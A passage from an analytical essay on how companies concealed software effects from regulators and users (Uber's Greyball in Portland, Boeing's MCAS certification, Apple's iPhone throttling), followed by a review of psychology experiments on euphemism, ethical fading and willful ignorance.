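The comparison also can't show whether Uber was denying rides to ordinary customers. City commissioner Nick Fish had worried that a company able to hide its cars from inspectors could also hide them from poor neighbourhoods. The bureau reviewed 246 complaints about taxis and ride-hailing companies and found no such pattern. Complaints are weak evidence, since a person whose app shows no cars is likely to blame the time of day or the weather, as Portland's inspectors might have if they had tried only once. The bureau acknowledged the limit of its findings, writing that it is "inherently difficult to prove a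 negative".

The bureau also surveyed 60 other American agencies that regulate ride-hailing, and 17 replied. Seven of them suspected that a company had used Greyball or something like it against them, and four said they had evidence. One agency's evidence was only that drivers seemed to take twice as long to arrive for undercover inspections. The agencies that replied may have been those with something to report, and the bureau's question was leading, because it told them that Greyball was "specifically designed to block regulators" before asking whether they suspected such software. The survey does show that most regulators had little chance of noticing it, since only eight of the 17 inspected cars on the street and only seven collected any data from the companies.

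### What Uber's staff thought

At least 50 people inside Uber knew about Greyball, and some of them doubted whether it was ethical or legal, according to The New York Times. The employees who spoke to the newspaper did so anonymously because they feared retaliation. They also said that Uber's legal team, led by general counsel Salle Yoo, had approved the tool, and that Ryan Graves, a senior vice president and board member, knew about it. Neither Yoo nor Graves responded to requests for comment.

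The newspaper reported only that Uber's legal team approved Greyball. The lawyers may have approved a tool for blocking fraudsters and hiding drivers from attackers, which would have been an easy decision. Or they may have approved its use on officials, which would mean that the company had considered its position and thought it could defend it. This is a general problem with dual-purpose functions, because somebody can get approval for the innocent use, and colleagues who have doubts about the other use will hear that the lawyers have already looked at it.

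Peter Henning, a law professor at Wayne State University, told the newspaper that Greyball might violate the federal law against computer misuse, or might amount to intentional obstruction of justice, depending on the place. He compared it to drivers slowing down when they see a police car, which he thought harmless, but said that Uber had gone far beyond that. Drivers who slow down at least obey the law while the officer is watching, whereas Uber's drivers kept working without permits while officers saw a false map.

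### Whether Greyball protected drivers

Uber drivers faced real danger in some countries. During clashes between taxi drivers and Uber in Paris in 2015, the singer Courtney Love wrote on Twitter that people were beating the cars with metal bats and had taken her driver hostage. Hiding cars' true positions from people who might attack them is a reasonable precaution, and Uber could hardly have told the attackers about it. Uber said that scrambling locations to protect drivers from competitors was still the tool's main use in 2017, and the available evidence does not contradict this.

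That defence does not apply to Portland, where Perrelli did not justify the tagging by the risk of violence. He wrote that Uber had been "deeply concerned that its driver-partners would be penalized financially" or otherwise. The company's most specific explanation, given to the authority that had asked for it, was that Greyball protected drivers from the city's fines.

Even this explanation leaves out Uber's own interest. In some cities where officials impounded cars or issued tickets, Uber generally covered the drivers' costs, and it estimated that each impounded car and each ticket cost it thousands of dollars in lost revenue. If it would have done the same in Portland, the fines the tool avoided were largely its own. Drivers still couldn't work while their cars were impounded, and some may not have known that the service had no permit. But Uber had put them at risk by launching without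 one, and it could have avoided this by waiting until April.

Uber's complaint about stings has slightly more basis than its statement suggests. Taxi companies did fight Uber through local politics, and in Tampa, Florida, Uber accused the transport authority of colluding with them. In Portland, the mayor named fairness as a reason for the lawsuit. If a regulator is acting for a company's competitors, the company has a grievance, but it can raise it in court, as carmakers did when they thought regulators had misread the law. Uber was already in federal court with Portland when it was showing the inspectors ghost cars. Greyball also kept the judge and the city from seeing a fact that bore directly on whether the city could enforce its rules in the meantime.

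Uber's explanations became narrower as the questions became more specific. It told the press that the tool was aimed at attackers, competitors and colluding opponents. Sullivan's statement of 8 March listed five general uses, and officials could fit only the last, riders who broke Uber's terms. KQED pointed out that he did not explicitly acknowledge a policy of using the tool against regulators. Perrelli, who had to answer a regulator with the power to revoke Uber's permit, gave details of the accounts, dates and fines. He also wrote that Uber used the term and the technology in "a host of ways" that should not concern the city. This was probably true, and it made the 17 accounts look like a small part of a large and mostly harmless practice, but it did not explain why Uber had tagged them.

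### The ban and the end of the investigations

In the same statement of 8 March, Sullivan announced that Uber was "expressly prohibiting" the use of Greyball to target action by local regulators, but said the ban would take some time to enforce fully because of the way Uber's systems were configured. He gave no further detail. The tags may not have recorded why staff had applied them, in which case somebody would have had to go through them to separate the officials from the fraudsters.

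The ban applied to only one use of the tool, but some news reports described it as the end of Greyball. Krisher wrote for the Associated Press that Uber had stopped using the software. Uber conceded on the day of the announcement that it was still using it, according to Willamette Week's *Uber Admits Its “Greyball” Software is Still Being Used* (2017). Keeping the software was consistent with Uber's explanation that it needed the tool to prevent fraud. Uber also worded its later assurances to Portland carefully. It told reporters in background information that it had not used Greyball since 2014 "with respect to regulators in Portland", according to Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software* (2017). Perrelli's letter went somewhat further, denying that Uber had used Greyball to exclude anyone in the city from a ride after 2014.

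Portland wanted the playbook and the software, and Uber did not hand them over voluntarily. Dan Saltzman, the commissioner in charge of transport, said Uber had seemed to indicate that there was no playbook, which he doubted. In May 2017 the city council voted to subpoena the company for the playbook, the software and any documents that described the "business purposes" of Greyball or VTOS. The request for documents was well chosen, because records written before anyone questioned a tool are better evidence of its purpose than a lawyer's letter written afterwards.

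Uber complied, and on 14 September 2017 the city closed its investigation. Monahan's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber* (2017) reported Saltzman's view that Uber was no longer "greyballing" regulators or customers. The city imposed no penalty, according to Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017), and the findings reported in the press that week came from the April audit. Saltzman also said that the city had "ensured" that Uber would not evade its regulators again. The bureau had recommended rules punishing any attempt to deceive officials with a fine or the loss of a permit. The council was still due to consider such rules later in the year, according to Government Technology's *Portland, Ore., Officials End Inquiry into Uber's Alleged Regulator-Dodging Software* (2017).

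In November 2017 the district attorney for Multnomah County, Rod Underhill, ruled that the city did not have to release the complete records produced under the subpoena, because they were trade secrets, so the public could not check them. Willamette Week's *District Attorney Rod Underhill Rules Uber’s Greyball Technology and Playbook* (2017) treated the playbook as one of those records, which suggests that Saltzman's doubts were justified. The ruling is defensible, since anyone who knew how Uber recognises fraud could avoid detection. But protecting Uber's fraud prevention in this way also hides the records of how it used Greyball on city inspectors. A company whose AI service quietly treats some accounts differently could make the same argument for keeping its criteria secret.

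Federal prosecutors in Northern California had meanwhile opened a criminal investigation. A grand jury demanded documents about how the tool worked and where Uber had used it, and Justice Department officials contacted the Philadelphia authority. Uber's board hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling to conduct its own inquiry. In May 2017, Reuters' sources could not say which crime the prosecutors suspected or whether they would charge anyone. It is unclear how the federal investigation ended.

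Uber apologised to Portland's mayor and commissioners in April 2018, under a new chief executive. In the letter, *Turning a page in Portland*, regional general manager Alejandro Chouza (2018) acknowledged "certain missteps" since December 2014 and said that Uber had at times fallen short of Portland's standards of collaboration and transparency, but he did not mention Greyball.

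## Boeing's MCAS and Apple's iPhone slowdown, where the stated purpose was real

Uber could truthfully say that Greyball prevented fraud, but that didn't explain why it had tagged Portland's inspectors. Boeing and Apple had a better defence, because their software really served its stated purpose. Neither company built its software to cheat a test, but each left out an effect of the software that mattered to other people.

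### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 so that it could compete quickly with a new fuel-efficient Airbus. Because the 737 sits low on the ground, engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the new model, the 737 MAX, handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher, which could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

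The problem also appeared in the high-speed wind-up turn, a corkscrew-like manoeuvre that manufacturers must fly for certification, in which the plane turns ever more sharply. As the pilot pulls back on the control column, the resistance should change smoothly, but on the MAX it slackened. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, which didn't solve the problem, and then turned to software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) read the angle of attack from a sensor near the nose and, if the angle was too high, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

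Boeing had a real engineering reason for MCAS. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which the company accepted in January 2021, notes that airliners would not be expected to fly a wind-up turn in normal service, but that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify the MAX if Boeing had not corrected the plane's handling.

MCAS was written to get the plane through a certification manoeuvre, but unlike Volkswagen's software, it had no means of recognising a test. It responded to the plane's speed and angle, and would have done the same for an FAA test pilot as for an airline crew.

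The 737 already had a speed trim system that, like MCAS, moved the stabiliser without a command from the pilot. The FAA later confirmed that MCAS was technically part of that system. But MCAS used the stabiliser for a new purpose. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, pointed out that MCAS moved it to change the feel of the control column rather than to trim the aircraft.

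Boeing had also put a system called MCAS on an Air Force tanker, with more safeguards. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let the pilot stop it by pulling back on the stick. The MAX's version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

### The decision to call it an addition to speed trim

Boeing's customers wanted their 737 pilots to be able to move to the MAX with little extra training. The FAA ranks this "differences training" from Level A to Level E. A pilot can complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, while Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator. Boeing wanted no more than Level B, and in early May 2013 the MAX's chief project engineer listed an autopilot change required by MCAS among the risks to that goal.

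Later that month a group of employees discussed the name. In an entry in Boeing's compliance database, quoted by the House committee, they complained that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money because manuals and training had to change. They suggested looking into dropping the name MCAS and covering the function as "revised speed trim". By 7 June they had agreed to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. The reason recorded in an email was that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact".

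The group presented the plan to an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work for the FAA, who agreed to it. The employees also intended to keep their presentation to the European regulator consistent with the plan.

Nobody at the meeting seems to have proposed saying anything untrue. MCAS was both an addition to speed trim and a new function, and the employees chose the description they expected to cause less work. We rarely have a record of why a company preferred one true description to another, so these minutes are better evidence of motive than the wording itself.

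Boeing replied to the committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, because its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name and had called it "new". The company added that the 2013 team had ultimately recommended keeping the name. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS and had sometimes called it new, but pointed out that the company's letter omitted the other half of the team's recommendation, which covered what to tell outsiders. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which is harsh on Boeing, but on this point it quotes the company's own records. It also acknowledges that no senior officials attended the meeting and that one might dismiss the episode in isolation.

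The link with speed trim made MCAS less visible in another case too. A November 2012 design memo included a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed to activate. One of Boeing's chief engineers later testified that the company dropped the light because the existing speed trim light covered the function. With a separate light, every MAX pilot would have learned that MCAS existed.

### What the FAA and the pilots knew

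The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) decides how much training a plane's pilots need, and a separate group decides whether the plane is airworthy. In a June 2015 briefing, Boeing staff told the AEG that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was correct at the time.

Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS, which had worked between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8, down to about Mach 0.2. The new version covered nearly the plane's whole speed range, including take-off and landing, and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing admitted to the US Department of Justice that it told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider range but did not tell the AEG.

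About three hours after the managers' approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the AEG for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material, saying that it operated far outside the normal range of flight. That description fit the old design and had gone out of date that morning. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

The House committee couldn't establish whether the pilot knew about it either, but his later messages suggest that he didn't. In November 2016 he found MCAS running at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them.

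The criminal charge is based on what Boeing admitted happened next: the two pilots, who by then knew that the AEG had incorrect information about MCAS, withheld the change from it. A week after the simulator session, the chief technical pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the AEG's draft training report because it was "outside normal operating envelope", and he gave the same reason again in January 2017. The AEG published its report in July with Level B training and no mention of MCAS. American airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention it either. This account comes from Boeing's admissions in an agreement to which the two pilots were not parties, and a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

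Boeing described the purpose of MCAS truthfully throughout, but what it told the AEG about when the system operated became false. The label "addition to speed trim" would have fit either version, so anyone who relied on it had no reason to notice that the system had changed.

Boeing also never told the FAA or MAX pilots about a result from its own simulator. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's internal documents noted this case and gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. No rule specifically required the company to disclose the result.

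The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not emphasise MCAS or review it in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, none of them specifically on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that fully informed staff would probably have required one, and that it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

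The FAA bears some responsibility too. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, and the MCAS information it did receive went to groups that weren't in contact with one another.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX indicated that the nose was much too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators noted that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, although MCAS moves the stabiliser faster. Boeing had itself compared MCAS to speed trim when describing it to regulators.

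Boeing sent airlines a bulletin after the crash that did not mention MCAS, then named the system in another message on 10 November. In January 2019 it was still defending its decision to leave MCAS out of the training material. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee that October that the manuals were meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the plane, not to teach them system details. This is a sensible general policy, since a manual that described everything would bury the important parts. It is less convincing as the reason for leaving out MCAS, because the reasons recorded in 2013 for playing it down were cost, certification and training.

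### The criminal case against Boeing

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to suspend the prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' relatives. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing estimated it had saved because the FAA did not require simulator training.

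The US Department of Justice treated the offence as the work of two pilots. It decided against an independent monitor partly because it found that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. This may be right about the deception of the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group from November 2016. But other people had planned three years earlier to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim. The department's own agreement with Boeing also quotes the chief technical pilot's remark, about another change to the flight controls, that a programme directive had told staff "to not create any differences". A pilot who disclosed the new range of MCAS would have gone against what his company had asked of him.

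In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal court in Fort Worth, rejected that deal. In May 2025 the department, now under the Trump administration, asked instead to withdraw the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). O'Connor allowed this in November but criticised the new deal for failing to secure "the necessary accountability". The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), so Boeing has admitted the facts but has not been convicted.

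Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had informed the AEG, the FAA would have required training that prevented both crashes. O'Connor accepted enough of this to rule that the dead were victims of Boeing's crime. The claim is plausible for the Lion Air crash, because the pilots had been told nothing about MCAS. It is weaker for the Ethiopian crash, because Boeing had by then described MCAS to airlines and the pilots still lost control, although a written message is a poor substitute for practice in a simulator.

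### Why Apple slowed old iPhones

Some iPhones were shutting down while their batteries still had plenty of charge. In a December 2017 statement quoted by iFixit, Apple explained that lithium-ion batteries become less able to supply peak current when they are cold, low on charge or old, and that the phone may then shut down to protect its components.

A battery's internal resistance grows with age, and the voltage it delivers drops by the current multiplied by that resistance. In an invented but realistic example, a battery at 3.7 volts has a resistance of 0.1 ohms when new, and the processor briefly draws 2.5 amps. The voltage falls by 0.25 volts to 3.45. Once wear has raised the resistance to 0.25 ohms, the same burst lowers the voltage to about 3.08. If the phone needs 3.2 volts, it shuts down, however much charge is left. Limiting the processor to half that current keeps the voltage near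 3.39, so the phone stays on but runs more slowly.

This was roughly Apple's remedy. In early 2017, iOS 10.2.1 limited the processor's peak performance on the iPhone 6, 6s and SE when the battery could not support it, and iOS 11.2 extended this to the iPhone 7 that December. 9to5Mac's *Geekbench developer links iPhone performance issues to battery age and iOS updates* reports that the developer Guilherme Rambo traced the change to powerd, a component that controls the speed of the processor and graphics chip.

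Apple had acknowledged the sudden shutdowns during 2017, but it had not told owners that the fix would slow their phones. Its December statement said that the feature would "smooth out the instantaneous peaks" when needed. This was technically accurate, but owners whose apps had become sluggish might not have recognised their problem from it.

### How speed measurements exposed the slowdown

Geekbench is a program that measures how fast a phone or computer runs, and its users upload at least several hundred thousand results a month. In September 2017, some of them complained that their iPhones were slow. Geekbench's founder wrote in *iPhone Performances and their Batteries* (Poole, 2018), a set of slides for a Canadian parliamentary committee, that his company found no obvious cause and could not reproduce the problem. Its test phones may have had healthy batteries. In December, a Reddit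 user advised people with slow iPhones to try a new battery, and others found that this raised their scores.

John Poole then plotted the uploaded single-core scores by iOS version, leaving out phones in low-power mode (Geekbench, 2017). The iPhone 6s's scores formed a single peak around the average under version 10.2.0. Several smaller peaks appeared at lower scores under 10.2.1, and they were more pronounced by 11.2. The iPhone 7's scores looked the same under every version he plotted until 11.2, when they began to resemble the 6s's.

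Batteries wear out gradually, so wear alone would have spread the scores out slowly, regardless of software releases. Poole concluded that Apple had introduced a limit that depended on the battery's condition. People whose phones feel slow are more likely to test them, which could have exaggerated the lower peaks, but that doesn't explain why the change reached the iPhone 7 almost a year after the 6s and with a different update. Apple confirmed the main points within days.

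Apple did nothing to hide the slowdown from tests, so a phone with a worn battery ran slowly on the Geekbench benchmark, just as it did for its owner. Software designed to deceive would have recognised the benchmark and run the phone at full speed, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

### The French fine and the American settlement

Halt Planned Obsolescence, a French campaign group, had pushed prosecutors to open an inquiry. In February 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million for a misleading commercial practice "by omission". According to iMore's *Apple fined 25 million euros in France for slowing down older iPhones*, the consumer authority DGCCRF noted that owners could not return to the earlier version of iOS and so had to change the battery or even buy a new phone. Apple also had to publish a notice on its website for a month.

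The campaigners celebrated a victory over "ready-to-rubbish practices" in a statement carried by Fortune (2020). But the authority objected to Apple's failure to inform users, not to the reduced performance, according to Jones Day's *Apple Settles with French Authorities over €25 Million Fine* (2020). In November 2020 Apple agreed to pay a further $113 million to settle with more than 30 American states over the same conduct.

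I would not infer from either payment that Apple slowed phones to sell new ones. A phone that shuts down at 40 per cent charge gives its owner more reason to buy another than a phone that opens apps slowly, so a company that wanted owners to replace their phones could have left the fault alone. But Apple's silence about the slowdown could have led owners to buy new phones, whatever Apple intended. Poole predicted that owners would think their phone was slow and replace it, when they only needed a new battery.

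### What the true descriptions left out

Apple told customers what problem it was solving but not that the fix slowed their phones. Owners who knew could have bought a new battery. Boeing told regulators which system MCAS belonged to, but the AEG never learned how much MCAS's scope had expanded. With that information, the AEG could have reconsidered Level B training and kept MCAS in the manuals, and pilots could have learned to recognise it.

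A true purpose is in one respect better cover than a false one, because it survives checking. The KBA's expert compared Audi's claim of engine protection with the temperatures at which the function switched, and the claim did not hold up. An FAA engineer who checked whether MCAS was part of speed trim would have found that it was, and might reasonably have looked no further. An iPhone owner who heard that Apple had dealt with the shutdowns would have found that the phone no longer shut down. Employees can also repeat a true description without feeling that they are deceiving anyone, which may be why the authorised representative saw nothing wrong with Boeing's description.

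The evidence about motive is stronger against Boeing, whose records show that employees chose their description of MCAS in order to avoid scrutiny. The French case against Apple rested on the omission, not on Apple's reasons for it, and a company may leave a technical detail out of an update notice without considering who might need it.

Honesty would also have helped Apple more than Boeing. By the French authority's reasoning, Apple's update would not have been objectionable with a plain notice, and iPhones already showed when they were in low-power mode. A fuller description of MCAS would not have removed its dependence on a single sensor, and Boeing has since had to change the design to use two. In December 2015 one of Boeing's own authorised representatives asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The FAA's engineers might have asked the same question if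 they had thought MCAS was new.

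## Experiments on whether a milder name changes judgement and conduct

Boeing employees described MCAS in modest terms so that regulators and airlines would ask less of them. A harmless name may also affect the staff themselves, leading them to carry on with something they would have refused to do under a plainer name. Company documents can't settle this, because people rarely write down that a word has put them at ease. The evidence comes from psychology, mostly from short experiments with strangers.

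### Moral disengagement and ethical fading

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, thought that people mostly behave decently because they expect to feel bad about themselves if they don't. They can avoid that discomfort when they do wrong by stopping their standards from applying to the act, which he called *moral disengagement*. One of the eight ways he listed of doing this is *euphemistic labelling*, giving the act a name that makes it sound harmless or respectable. Others include passing responsibility to a superior, spreading it across a group, and playing down the harm.

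Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argued that people act in their own interest while falsely believing that they have kept to their principles, because they lose sight of the ethical side of the decision. According to Notre Dame News, Ann Tenbrunsel defines ethical fading as a process in which a person doesn't realise that a decision has ethical implications and so doesn't apply ethical criteria to it. She and Messick named four things that make this easier: euphemisms, a slippery slope on which each decision is only slightly worse than the last, mistakes about what caused a harm, and the limits of seeing everything from one's own position.

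Suppose someone asked an engineer whether anything was wrong with the software he was working on. If Bandura is right, the engineer would have an answer ready, because he has already had to quiet his conscience. If his ethical concerns have faded, the question would surprise him. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, apply the idea of ethical fading to bargaining and argue that not all unethical behaviour is intentional. That would partly excuse the engineer, whereas Bandura's theory would not.

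Under both theories, names are one influence among several, so neither implies that a label alone can keep people compliant. One experiment suggests that Bandura's mechanisms also respond differently to circumstances. In *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying*, a repeated within-subjects study, participants were much readier to justify bullying morally when the victim was mean than in the other situations, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Their use of euphemistic labels differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations between situations. School bullying is very different from engine software, but the result fits the idea that a mild word can ease people's consciences in most situations, while a moral justification needs some facts to support it.

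### Three effects of a name

A name like "acoustic function" could affect the people who use it in three ways. It could hide the facts, so a colleague never learns there is anything to object to. It could soften people's judgement of facts they already know. Or it could give them an excuse they can offer an auditor, a colleague or themselves without quite lying.

Experiments can partly separate these effects. If a name works only by hiding the facts, its influence should disappear once people learn what the function does, but a softening effect should remain. An excuse can work even if nobody believes it, including the person who makes it, so its effect should appear in how listeners treat the speaker and in what people do when they can claim not to have known.

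### Judging someone else's act

*Controlling the narrative*, by Walker, Turpin and colleagues (Cognition, 2021), reports four studies with 1,906 US residents that are relevant to all three effects. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, participants read short statements containing either an agreeable or a disagreeable term, such as that Emily worked at a "meat processing plant" or at a "slaughterhouse". In the first two studies, they rated how much they agreed with the action and judged whether the statement was true, deceptive or a lie. In the third, they judged the person who made the statement. In the fourth, some of them also received factual details about the event.

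The agreeable terms made people judge the actions more favourably. This might not be a bias, because "meat processing plant" and "slaughterhouse" don't convey the same information. A plant may only pack meat, so a reader could sensibly think better of Emily for working there. The fourth study tested this by adding details, which reduced the influence of the wording without eliminating it, so part of the effect came from what the milder term left out. Participants may still have had gaps to fill, since the added details were only a few sentences long.

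Participants also considered both kinds of description largely honest, and they judged speakers who used them much more moral and trustworthy than liars. This supports the idea of a name as an excuse, but liars are a low standard. For someone tempted to use a mild word, a colleague who speaks plainly would be a more useful comparison.

Walker's dissertation *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), which reports eight experiments with 4,828 participants, comes closer to that comparison. American partisans thought speakers who used their own side's language were more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who described the same events neutrally, and thought speakers who used the other side's language were less so. If a company's staff behave at all like partisans, they might approve more of a speaker who uses the in-house name for a function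 than of one who uses the plain name. Nobody has shown that they do, and loyalty to a party is probably stronger than loyalty to a department's vocabulary.

The best evidence that a name can soften judgement when the facts stay the same comes from research on interrogation. Ohio University (2019) reported five experiments in which both liberals and conservatives reacted more negatively to "torture" than to "enhanced interrogation", even when the descriptions under the two labels were identical. Three of the experiments took place in the weeks after the US Senate published its 2014 report on the CIA's treatment of terrorism suspects, when many participants had presumably heard the facts on the news. However, "torture" is also the name of a crime, so participants may have read it as a legal claim as well as a description.

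Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, studied how outsiders judge bribery and fraud, which are closer to what happened at the carmakers. Across 3,081 participants, euphemisms made the wrongdoing seem less serious and made people less inclined to punish it. According to Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, this influence persisted even after participants had read an accurate description. If that is right, a mild name can affect an investigation even after the investigators have learned the truth, because it shaped their first impression.

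Gorodnicheva and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 38 people in Russia as they read 40 short stories, each in three versions. In one story, a doctor asks a blood donor about his HIV status, and the donor lies about it in the plainly worded version, conceals it in the euphemistic version and talks about it in the harmless version. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants gave the plainly worded violations an average of 4.09, the euphemistic ones 3.61 and the harmless versions 0.74. The researchers checked that the words' length, frequency and emotional tone did not explain the gap.

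Even so, participants rated the euphemistic versions far closer to the plain ones than to the harmless ones. Softer wording made a serious wrong seem about half a point less bad. That figure may overstate the effect, because lying and concealing are arguably different acts and each participant could compare all the versions. When a separate group of 50 people rated the same stories on a scale from 1 to 3, the averages were 2.14 and 2.01. The team had not preregistered its plan.

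The brain recordings are less informative than the ratings. About half a second after appearing, plain words produced a larger electrical response than euphemisms, which the researchers interpret as readers reappraising the event. But the harmless control words did too. The researchers suggest that these words stood out among so many violations. That is plausible, but it makes the response harder to interpret as a measure of moral judgement.

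But milder wording can fail completely. *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism* reports that this phrase does not work, though many people use it with good intentions. *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, an experiment with six scenarios about corporate social responsibility, showed that euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable, but also led people to judge ethical ones more favourably. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review research on framing and call its effects powerful but "not inevitable", because people can always describe an issue to themselves in another way.

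### One game under two names

These experiments measured opinions about what other people had done. There is less evidence about what people do themselves, which is what a claim about compliant staff concerns. In the classic experiment, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had people play a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

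In experiments with American students and with Israeli pilots and their instructors, Liberman and colleagues told some players that they were playing the "Community Game" and others that they were playing the "Wall Street Game". The rules and payoffs were the same. According to Mitchell Hamline law school's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), people were far less likely to cooperate in the Wall Street Game, and most ended up with fewer points. People who had predicted how the players would behave greatly underestimated the influence of the name, and the players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate.

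The players knew the payoffs, so the name hid nothing from them. The reference to Wall Street may have made them judge defecting less harshly, because selfishness seems normal there. But the game ran over several rounds, and players gained from cooperating only if the other player cooperated too. Both players had heard the name, so each could use it to predict what the other would do. That could explain the result without any change in their morals.

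The same may be true in a company. An engineer who hears colleagues talk about the "acoustic function" learns that they treat it as ordinary work and that he would stand out if he objected. The name would then be a signal of his colleagues' attitudes rather than a disguise for the software. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* makes the related point that people hold on to a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it.

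Moral wording can also improve conduct. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, from 2021, reports that players under moral labels cooperated more and were more willing to pay to punish others. If this carried over to companies, calling the software "cycle-beating" might have made someone more likely to act on it. The Volkswagen engineer who wrote that in 2006 did not stop the software, but he was only one engineer and the company had a production deadline to meet.

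Fines, as well as names, can change how people see a decision. *Stumbling into bad behavior*, a 2011 article by Bazerman and Tenbrunsel reprinted by Almendron, describes an experiment in which participants could break an agreement. Those who faced a modest fine for doing so cheated more than those who faced none. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel explain that people saw an ethical choice when there was no fine and a financial choice when there was one. Talk of fines per car, which Volkswagen's quality supervisor heard in 2014, could similarly distract people from the ethics, whatever they called the software.

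### People who avoid learning the effects of their choices

A harmless name may matter most to colleagues who don't know what a function does and would rather not find out. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied such avoidance with a version of the *dictator game*, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. According to *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, the basic choice was to take $5 and give $5, or take $6 and give $1.

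In another version of the game, deciders saw only their own payoffs. The option that paid them more, $6, might be bad for the other person or good for both. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Some chose not to, and fair choices became less common. Someone who takes the $6 without looking can say that he didn't know how it would affect the other person, and that he would have chosen differently if he had.

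Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure to rule out other explanations and confirmed the result. If people avoid the information even when nobody can link them to their choices, the excuse must be partly for their own benefit.

*No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* reports that the pattern did not appear when the choice concerned bribes. It notes that the social norm against taking the best bribe may be weaker in some settings than the norm of sharing. People who feel little pressure to behave well don't need an excuse. The same could be true of engineers, if some of them saw beating a laboratory test as a technical game and never felt that they had anything to avoid knowing.

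The preregistered 2026 experiment by tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, is a more serious challenge to the usual interpretation. The same participants made choices in several situations. In one, they divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities, so they had nothing to gain personally. In each situation, they chose once with all the payoffs visible and once with the option to leave some hidden.

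The option to stay ignorant shifted choices by 12.09 percentage points when participants' own money was at stake and by 12.52 points when it wasn't. A wish to be selfish with a clean conscience can't explain the second shift. Some people seem to skip the information because they dislike weighing one charity against another, and others because they aren't paying attention. In a third situation, where the hidden figures involved no conflict, 13.45 per cent still didn't look at them.

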